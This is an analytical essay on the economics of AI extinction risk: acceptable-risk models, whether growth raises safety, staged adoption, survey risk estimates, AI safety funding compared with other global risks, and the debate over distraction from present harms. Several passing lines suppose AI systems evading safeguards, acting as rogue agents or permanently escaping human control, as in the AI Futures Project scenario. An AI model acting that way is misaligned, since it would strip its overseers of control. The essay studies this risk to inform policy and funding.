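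Caring more about the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk of extinction from AI. If AI doesn't extend lives, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as people discount the future less, because extinction would be a greater loss to them. If AI does extend lives, the acceptable risk can rise above 90 percent, since every later generation would live longer too. That figure depends partly on the population growing faster for ever. In another example, with a fixed number of births and no discounting, doubling life expectancy justifies a risk of at most 50 percent.

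Jones treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Many people would consider extinction much worse, so they should accept less risk than the table shows.

The table also compares using AI now with never using it, and leaves out the option of waiting until it is safer. If AI would cut the death rate by half a percentage point, a year's delay raises each person's chance of dying by the same amount. Leaving aside the lost growth, a year of safety work is therefore worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about half a point. A 25 percent risk could be acceptable if the alternative is never having AI, but far too high if two more years of work would reduce it to 20 percent. An Effective Altruism Forum post on *The A.I. Dilemma* adds pauses to Jones's model, and according to a correction from August 2025, pausing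 is the best choice in some cases.

### Whether growth itself makes people safer

Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner argue that stopping technological development would not make society safe, because nuclear weapons and dangerous pathogens already exist and would continue to pose the same danger every year.

Suppose existing technology carries a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe each year until better defences arrive, which takes 100 years at the current pace. The total risk is 9.5 percent. If technology advances twice as fast, the defences arrive after 50 years and the total risk is 4.9 percent. But some risks come with each new invention, however quickly inventions arrive. Ten inventions that each carry a 1 percent risk have a total risk of 9.6 percent. If rushing doubles the risk of each one, the total rises to 18 percent.

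Wealth can also make people safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, describe an "existential risk Kuznets curve", in which danger first rises with technology and then falls as richer people give up more consumption for safety. Jakub Growiec and Klaus Prettner give the formula for the yearly risk in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025):

risk = constant × C^ε × x^β

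C is consumption and x is the fraction of output that people consume; they give up the remaining 1 − x for safety. Growth raises the first term, and spending on safety lowers the second. The December 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* concludes that the growth rate that minimizes total risk is usually above zero and may be high.

There is some evidence that richer societies buy more safety. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) cites the rising share of spending that goes to health and the sharp increase in research on alternative energy. But people benefit directly from their own health care, while everyone shares the benefit of preventing extinction. A commenter in a 2019 forum discussion, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, objected that rivalry drives dangerous technology more than low income does, since a country that fears conquest will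 build risky weapons however rich it is.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner allow for this, saying that acceleration can raise total risk if policy fails badly enough or if acceleration is itself dangerous. Critics of the AI race think both conditions hold. The main result is also about faster progress in all technologies at once, so it isn't an argument for speeding up AI alone while biosecurity and AI safety advance at their old pace. And the Kuznets curve is a reason to spend more on safety as incomes rise, so it doesn't support the view that growth makes such spending unnecessary.

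### Slow adoption while people learn

*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) models when each industry should switch from an old technology to a faster-growing one that may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some industries that have switched will be unable to switch back. An industry should therefore switch only when the extra output exceeds the expected loss, which depends on how likely a disaster is, how likely the industry is to be stuck, and how much damage would follow.

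Each year without a disaster should lower people's estimate of the chance that the technology is disastrous. Suppose they initially put that chance at 20 percent, and a disastrous technology has about a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster in any given year. After ten years without one, their estimate should fall to about 8 percent, and after 20 years to about 3 percent. The best policy is therefore to adopt the technology first in the industries where a disaster would do the least damage, then add others at an increasing pace.

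If a new technology could cause great damage, faster growth in that technology eventually becomes a reason to adopt it more slowly. A more capable technology does more harm when something goes wrong, and a short delay loses little of the total benefit because the benefits keep growing. Companies adopt the technology too fast because they pay for only part of the damage. Industry-specific taxes could correct this. If such taxes are impractical, governments could ban the technology in the most dangerous industries until the risk of disaster is low.

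Acemoglu and Lensman assume that people learn about the danger at the same rate however widely they use the technology. According to *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, in Economic Policy, Joshua Gans disputes the case for a pause on this point. He argues that a pause is worthwhile only if people can learn about the harms during it or are already very worried. This favours using AI cautiously over not using it at all, at least for harms such as disinformation that show up on a small scale first.

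The model fits extinction less well. Industries in the model survive a disaster and can change course, but nobody can learn from a disaster that kills everyone. Ten years without a disaster from weak systems are also poor evidence about much stronger ones. The model only works if people discount the future at a higher rate than the new technology grows, so it can't describe growth of 20 or 30 percent a year at ordinary discount rates.

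### Where the risk estimates come from

All these calculations need a probability of catastrophe. Jones cites Katja Grace and colleagues' 2024 survey of more than 2,500 researchers who had published in leading AI outlets. Shulman and Thornley rely mainly on Ord and also cite Joseph Carlsmith, who studied the risk from AI systems that seek power.

| Estimate by | Outcome | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
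| Researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues | Existential catastrophe from AI | Depends on the question | Median 5% or 10%, mean above 10% |
| Ord | Existential catastrophe from AI | 100 years | 10% |
| Carlsmith | Existential catastrophe from AI | Before 2070 | Over 10% |
| Jones's baseline | Extinction, with no safety spending | About a decade | 1% |

Ord's estimate of a 10 percent risk over a century averages about 1 percent per decade. He multiplies a 50 percent chance of human-level AI within the century by a 20 percent chance that such AI leads to catastrophe. Anyone who agrees with Ord about the danger but expects human-level AI within a decade or two should put the near-term risk well above 1 percent, and so should consider Jones's figure too low.

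The outcomes also differ, because an existential catastrophe can leave people alive but permanently without power, and the value of a statistical life puts a price only on death. However, Jones's formula requires the risk without any safety work, which should be higher than researchers' forecasts because the researchers presumably expect some safety work to happen.

Surveys of AI researchers have a poor record for consistency. Shulman and Thornley note that rephrasing a question in an earlier survey changed the answers implausibly. Lashkari quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI, who complained that many of the questions take the existential-risk perspective for granted. Lashkari also quotes a harsher critic who calls the survey part of a well-funded panic campaign. A survey's sponsorship is a reason to check its wording and who answered, but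 it doesn't show that the true risk is lower than respondents estimated.

Under Jones's assumption about how effective safety spending is, a 1 percent risk justifies spending nothing, while a 5 percent risk justifies spending several percent of GDP. Shulman and Thornley assume the spending is more effective, and on that assumption a 1 percent risk is more than enough to justify it.

### Whether money buys safety

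Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, points out in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) that nobody has measured how much safety research lowers the risk. His model's results depend heavily on the size of that effect. The model uses a scenario from the AI Futures Project in which AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance that people permanently lose control.

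To keep the danger below a fixed monthly limit, safety research would have to halve it almost six times. If a company puts all its computing power into safety, each halving takes about three months, so the work takes at least 17 months. If rivals would catch up after a 12-month delay, the company has 30 months in total. Gan calculates that no policy can meet both the risk limit and the deadline if research is less than 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes. With productivity a little above that minimum, one policy leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services. All of these figures come from the AI Futures Project's judgements, not data.

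Jones's model also has a single decision-maker, while real AI companies compete. He describes their situation to Gilson as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company keeps racing because it expects the others to race anyway and thinks it may be safer than they are. Public money for safety research wouldn't change that incentive, and a company with better safeguards might use them to justify a faster release. Jones suggests paying for the research with a tax on AI chips, which would also make racing more expensive.

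A large budget can be worthwhile overall even if the last part isn't. Suppose $100 billion a year prevents $500 billion of expected harm, and $300 billion prevents $600 billion. The larger budget returns twice its cost, but the extra $200 billion prevents only $100 billion of harm. Jones's formula includes diminishing returns, but it assumes that the first dollars are only slightly more effective than the average dollar would be if spending equaled a year's GDP. If a few cheap measures could remove much of the risk, the formula would undervalue a small budget and overvalue a very large one.

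The field would also struggle to absorb the money quickly. At $1 million a year per researcher, including computing, 1 percent of American GDP would pay for more than 300,000 researchers. In slides from August 2025, Jones describes spending $100 billion a year, a third of 1 percent of GDP, as straightforward to justify. Even that would pay for 100,000 people at the same rate, unless most of it went to computing or physical defences.

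Early spending could also help funders decide how much more to spend. If researchers tested several safeguards on AI systems that were trying to evade them, they would get a first estimate of what another billion dollars could buy.

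## How much attention AI risk receives, compared with other priorities

Funders expect to give about $2 billion to AI safety in 2026, roughly triple the 2025 amount. That is less than 1% of what Jones recommends for the United States alone, but the largest foundation in the field now gives about half its money to AI. Whether either share is appropriate depends partly on when funding should be proportional to expected impact.

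### When to divide money in proportion

Suppose that each doubling of spending on a problem prevents the same additional amount of harm. Economists call these logarithmic returns. A funder with a budget B who spends xᵢ on problem i then has to solve:

maximise Σ wᵢ · ln(xᵢ), where Σ xᵢ = B

wᵢ / xᵢ is equal for all problems, so xᵢ = B · wᵢ / Σ wⱼ

The second line holds because the last dollar spent on each problem must do equal good, or the funder could do more good by moving money between problems. Each problem's share of the budget therefore equals its share of the total weight. The weight w is the probability of the harm, multiplied by its size and by leverage, the fraction of the harm that each doubling of spending prevents.

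| Problem | Probability | Harm if it happens | Prevented by each doubling | Weight | Best share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 1,000 | 1% | 0.2 | 20% |
| B | 20% | 100 | 3% | 0.6 | 60% |
| C | 100% | 10 | 2% | 0.2 | 20% |

In this invented example, A and B have the same expected harm, but B gets three times as much money because spending on it works three times as well. A's share of the money would rise to 71 percent if each doubling of spending on A prevented 10 percent of its harm, and fall to about 2 percent if each doubling prevented 0.1 percent. Nobody has measured how well spending on AI risk works, so errors of that size are quite possible.

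The best split also depends on how benefits rise with spending. If they rose with the square root of spending, the best shares would be proportional to the squares of the weights, and B would get 82 percent.

The rule applies to everyone's combined spending. If other funders had already put $80 million into B, someone with another $20 million should split it between A and C. A foundation can therefore give half its budget to AI risk without believing AI is half of the world's problems.

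### Philanthropic money

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, a website through which donors fund projects, lists 13 funding sources. The totals below are sums of the bulletin's estimates.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
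| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | $32 million | $138 million |
| **Total** | **$566 million** | **$1.85 billion** |

The 2026 total probably overstates what researchers will spend this year. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) describes grants of more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research and $68 million over three years to Epoch AI. Longview's $200 million was a target on a hiring page that it has since removed. The OpenAI Foundation hasn't published a list of its AI grants, and Macroscopic's $100 million also covers animal welfare and other causes. Some money is counted twice because Coefficient also funds other grantmakers. However, the total leaves out several smaller funders.

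Coefficient's own figures are more reliable. It committed $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field, and it is on track to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. Manifund's higher figure for 2025 includes another fund, for global catastrophic risks in general. Most of Coefficient's money comes from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, so more than half of the field's philanthropic income depends on them.

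AI has also grown as a share of Coefficient's giving. The foundation directed just over $1 billion to all causes in 2025, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), so AI received about a third. The Next Web (2026) reports that Coefficient is on track to give $2 billion this year, about half of it to global health charities. If that is right, nearly all the rest will go to AI.

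### Governments and companies

The British government's AI Security Institute is the best-funded public body for testing advanced AI. The department responsible for it budgeted £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million a year for the four years after that (DSIT, 2025). The national weather service was to get six times as much over those four years. In October 2026 the government added £120 million ($161 million), according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

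The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is much smaller. Congress gave it $10 million for 2026, according to *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), a letter from members of Congress who want more. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts its current budget at $11 million. The administration has requested $28 million for 2027, while proposing cuts to the rest of CAISI's parent agency. CAISI's tasks include promoting American AI abroad, so not all of its budget is for reducing risk.

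The largest gap in these figures is AI companies' spending on their own safety research. The companies don't report it separately, and it is hard to define because work that makes a model follow instructions also makes it a better product. Their outside contributions are often in kind. Nvidia has promised British researchers computing that it values at $250 million over five years, and OpenAI and Anthropic are offering up to £200 million in credits and access for a British biosecurity programme.

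Furman estimates that American spending on data centres is $840 billion a year, more than 400 times the roughly $2 billion that philanthropists and these two government institutes spend on AI safety. But the $2 billion excludes spending by companies. If companies spent 1 percent as much on safety as is spent on data centres, that would add $8.4 billion, about four times the current count.

### People to spend it on

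About 1,100 people worked full-time at AI safety organisations in September 2025, up from about 400 in 2022. About 600 did technical research, and the other 500 worked on areas such as policy and advocacy. These figures leave out many Chinese groups, as well as academics who work on safety without using the label. They also include some people who mostly study other things. For example, the total includes 25 people from a Cambridge research centre that may devote only about a quarter of its work to advanced AI.

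The number of people working on AI risk is probably well above 1,100 by now. DSIT reports that the AI Security Institute alone has more than 100 technical staff, twice as many as in the 2025 count. Research fellowships expect 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, although many accept fewer than 3 percent of applicants.

Even if the field has grown to 2,000 people, this year's philanthropic commitments exceed $900,000 per person. That is close to the $1 million a year assumed earlier for one researcher, including computing, which suggests that money is no longer the main shortage in some parts of the field. Coefficient's recruitment post *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* estimates that a new employee would direct at least $30 million in the first year. Without that person, the money would usually go unspent for another year.

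Anyone writing a recruitment post has an obvious reason to stress the shortage. One commenter named five organisations that could each make good use of another $10 million and asked why Coefficient didn't fund them. A Coefficient grantmaker replied that some groups could make good use of more money, but not good enough to meet its standard, and that others were waiting to be reviewed. Both answers imply that an extra dollar now does less good than the size of the problem suggests. The wait for review should shorten as Coefficient hires.

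Funding for AI safety may grow substantially. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) cites an estimate that new philanthropists could spend $37 billion to $100 billion a year on all causes. If 5 percent of that went to AI safety, the field's income would double or more than triple, depending on the total. The benefit would depend largely on how quickly the field can train managers and grantmakers.

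### Climate change, pandemics and nuclear war

The spending figures in the table count different things for each problem, so they are only a guide to scale. The climate finance figures come from the Climate Policy Initiative, the pandemic figures from the World Bank and the World Health Organization (WHO), and the nuclear figures from the budget of the American agency that works to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The last column gives Toby Ord's estimates from *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk.

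| Problem | Money per year | What the figure covers | Existential risk over 100 years (Ord) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | About $2 billion (2026) | Philanthropy worldwide and two government institutes | 1 in 10 |
| Climate change | $1.9 trillion (2023) | Public and private investment worldwide | 1 in 1,000 |
| Pandemics | $31 billion (2022 estimate) | What the world needs to spend on preparedness | 1 in 30, engineered only |
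| Nuclear war | About $2.5 billion (2024) | American nonproliferation programmes | 1 in 1,000 |

Most climate finance buys things that investors expect to pay for themselves, such as solar farms and electric cars, so philanthropy is a fairer comparison. The ClimateWorks Foundation estimates that donors gave between $9 billion and $16 billion to limiting climate change in 2023, five to nine times the funding expected for AI safety this year. Work on nuclear risk receives less than AI safety, with foundations giving only some tens of millions of dollars a year.

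Ord puts the chance that nuclear war permanently ruins humanity's prospects at 1 in 1,000, and the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at 5 percent. Shulman and Thornley use the second figure, which should matter far more to anyone who cares mainly about people alive today.

Some of these problems also do great harm without threatening extinction. The WHO attributes about 15 million excess deaths to the first two years of Covid-19, and it once projected that climate change would cause about 250,000 extra deaths a year between 2030 and 2050. If Ord's 10 percent is read as the chance that AI kills 8 billion people over the next century, the expected toll is 8 million deaths a year. A probability of about 0.3 percent would bring that toll down to the climate figure. But researchers derived the climate figure from data on heat, disease and hunger, while Ord's estimate is a personal judgement,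 so a funder who distrusts such judgements will rank the problems very differently.

By Ord's estimates, AI gets more than its share of funding from philanthropists who focus on catastrophes. If spending were equally effective against each of the four existential risks in the table, AI should get about 74 percent of the total and engineered pandemics about 25 percent. Coefficient has given more than $150 million to biosecurity so far this year, about 15 percent of what it expects to commit to AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, financed mainly by the investor Jaan Tallinn until this year, gave 86 percent of its 2025 grants to AI and about 7 percent to biosecurity, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. But governments already pay for most pandemic preparedness, so donors who try to fill gaps have a reason to give more to AI.

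### Notice from the public and from governments

In a 2025 Pew Research Center survey, half of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI's growing role in daily life, up from 37 percent in 2021, and only a tenth were more excited than concerned. In YouGov polls that year, roughly two-fifths said they were concerned that AI might end the human race. Expressing concern in a survey requires no sacrifice, so these answers show that the worry is common, but not that voters would give up other things to reduce the risk.

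News coverage is harder to interpret. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) observe in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* that the press has given plenty of space to critics of extinction warnings as well as to those who issue them. A count of articles that mention extinction would therefore include many that dismiss the risk.

Government budgets are a better measure, because money ministers spend on one priority can't go to another. Britain's October budget included more than £415 million for AI security, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026). Only £120 million of that goes to the AI Security Institute. The rest is for biosecurity and network defence, which would be useful even if AI never escaped human control. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) also lists £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit to investigate incidents with rogue AI agents.

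This attention seems to follow incidents more than arguments. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* links the new money to the security failures at OpenAI and Anthropic. Two days before the announcement, governments and companies around the world took websites offline because AI models had found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language. In the United States, political attention also rose after the Hugging Face attack. Budgets set in response to incidents may favour the kinds of harm that have already happened, such as hacking, over those that haven't.

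### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

Some critics think AI already gets plenty of attention, but that warnings about extinction direct it to the wrong problems. The research and advocacy group AlgorithmWatch makes this case in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, 2025). Loi and his colleagues accept that long-term risks exist, but object to calculations in which even a small chance of extinction outweighs every present harm because it is multiplied by countless future generations. They argue that a violation of someone's rights can never outweigh a number that large, so the calculation fixes priorities before anyone has debated them.

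Loi and colleagues also think this way of setting priorities suits AI companies, because a firm can look responsible by funding research on superintelligence while avoiding responsibility for discrimination, manipulation or its data centres' energy use. As evidence of influence, they point to $336 million that Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety, and to a technology fellow it placed with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later helped to lead the Senate's work on AI. They add that rights violations can weaken democracy, which may leave it unable to cope with a catastrophe.

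Their objection to the arithmetic is strong against arguments that count trillions of future people, but much weaker against Jones or Shulman and Thornley, whose cases don't depend on future generations. The evidence of influence shows that money bought access, but it doesn't show that work on present harms lost anything as a result.

Swoboda and colleagues test each premise of the distraction argument. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold, to $25.2 billion, while extinction was in the news, but they find no evidence that the warnings caused the rise and think it more likely that ChatGPT caused both. They also note that academics and civil society figures signed the best-known statement on extinction risk alongside company executives. One author works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI's dangers, so the review isn't neutral. Even so, the lack of evidence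 for causation is a weakness in the distraction argument.

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (PNAS, 2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, report three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that described AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms to society, or stressed its benefits, and then said how worried they were about various risks. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias. Participants in every group worried much more about immediate harms than about catastrophe.

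This is good evidence that worrying about one risk doesn't make people worry less about another, at least right after they read a few headlines. It can't show what years of such coverage would do. More importantly, AlgorithmWatch's complaint is mainly about money and political time, which are limited in a way that worry isn't. If a parliamentary committee spends its session on superintelligence, it has less time for biased hiring software.

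A British case comes closer to that complaint. In February 2025, the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Serious risks did displace a present harm from the institute's work, but the government gave national security and crime as its reasons, so the case doesn't show that talk of extinction was responsible. A better test would be to track the budgets and working hours of regulators and foundations over several years, and check whether work on present harms shrinks when work on extreme risks grows.

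### Actual spending against the proposed standards

In the forum post *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude, or factors of ten), Impatient_Longtermist (October 2025) compared Jones's results with actual spending and concluded that the United States should spend 3,000 to 15,000 times as much. The comparison used a worldwide total of just over $100 million for 2024, which was too low, since Coefficient alone committed $168 million that year. With this year's $2 billion, the same calculation gives a multiple of about 150 to 750.

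The size of the shortfall depends on the assumptions, and under some of them there is none.

| Standard | Spending per year | Compared with $2 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Jones's minimum, 1% of American GDP | $320 billion | 160 times as much |
| Jones's baseline with all ten years of costs, 1% risk | Nothing | Less |
| The same, 5% risk | $2.7 trillion | About 1,300 times as much |
| AI part of Shulman and Thornley's package | Up to $1 billion | Half as much or less |

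Shulman and Thornley's figure is small because it covers only the cost of specific measures they could identify, rather than estimating the most that would be worth spending.

A donor who can choose any cause faces a stricter test than a regulator. A commenter on the forum post notes that the best global health charities save a life for about $5,000, compared with the $10 million that Jones's method allows. At that price, $2 billion would save 400,000 lives. To match that, a year of AI safety spending would have to lower the chance of human extinction by about 1 in 20,000, counting only people alive now. That is a small change, but nobody can yet show that the money achieves it, whereas health charities have measured results.

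Hanson would give AI risk one chapter in 20 of a book about the future, or 5 percent. Two funders give AI a far larger share: it receives about half of Coefficient's giving and most of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's. As a share of all charity, though, AI safety receives far less than 5 percent. Americans gave about $590 billion to all charities in 2024, according to Giving USA, and this year's worldwide AI safety philanthropy is only about 0.3 percent of that. The two funders are the better comparison because Hanson's complaint is about futurists, and by his standard they concentrate too heavily on AI. They could answer that AI may do far more harm than he assumes, and much sooner.

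US federal spending on AI safety looks low even by a modest standard. CAISI's $11 million budget is about a ninetieth of the maximum annual AI spending in Shulman and Thornley's package. Other agencies fund some safety research, but they would have to spend many times CAISI's budget to close that gap.
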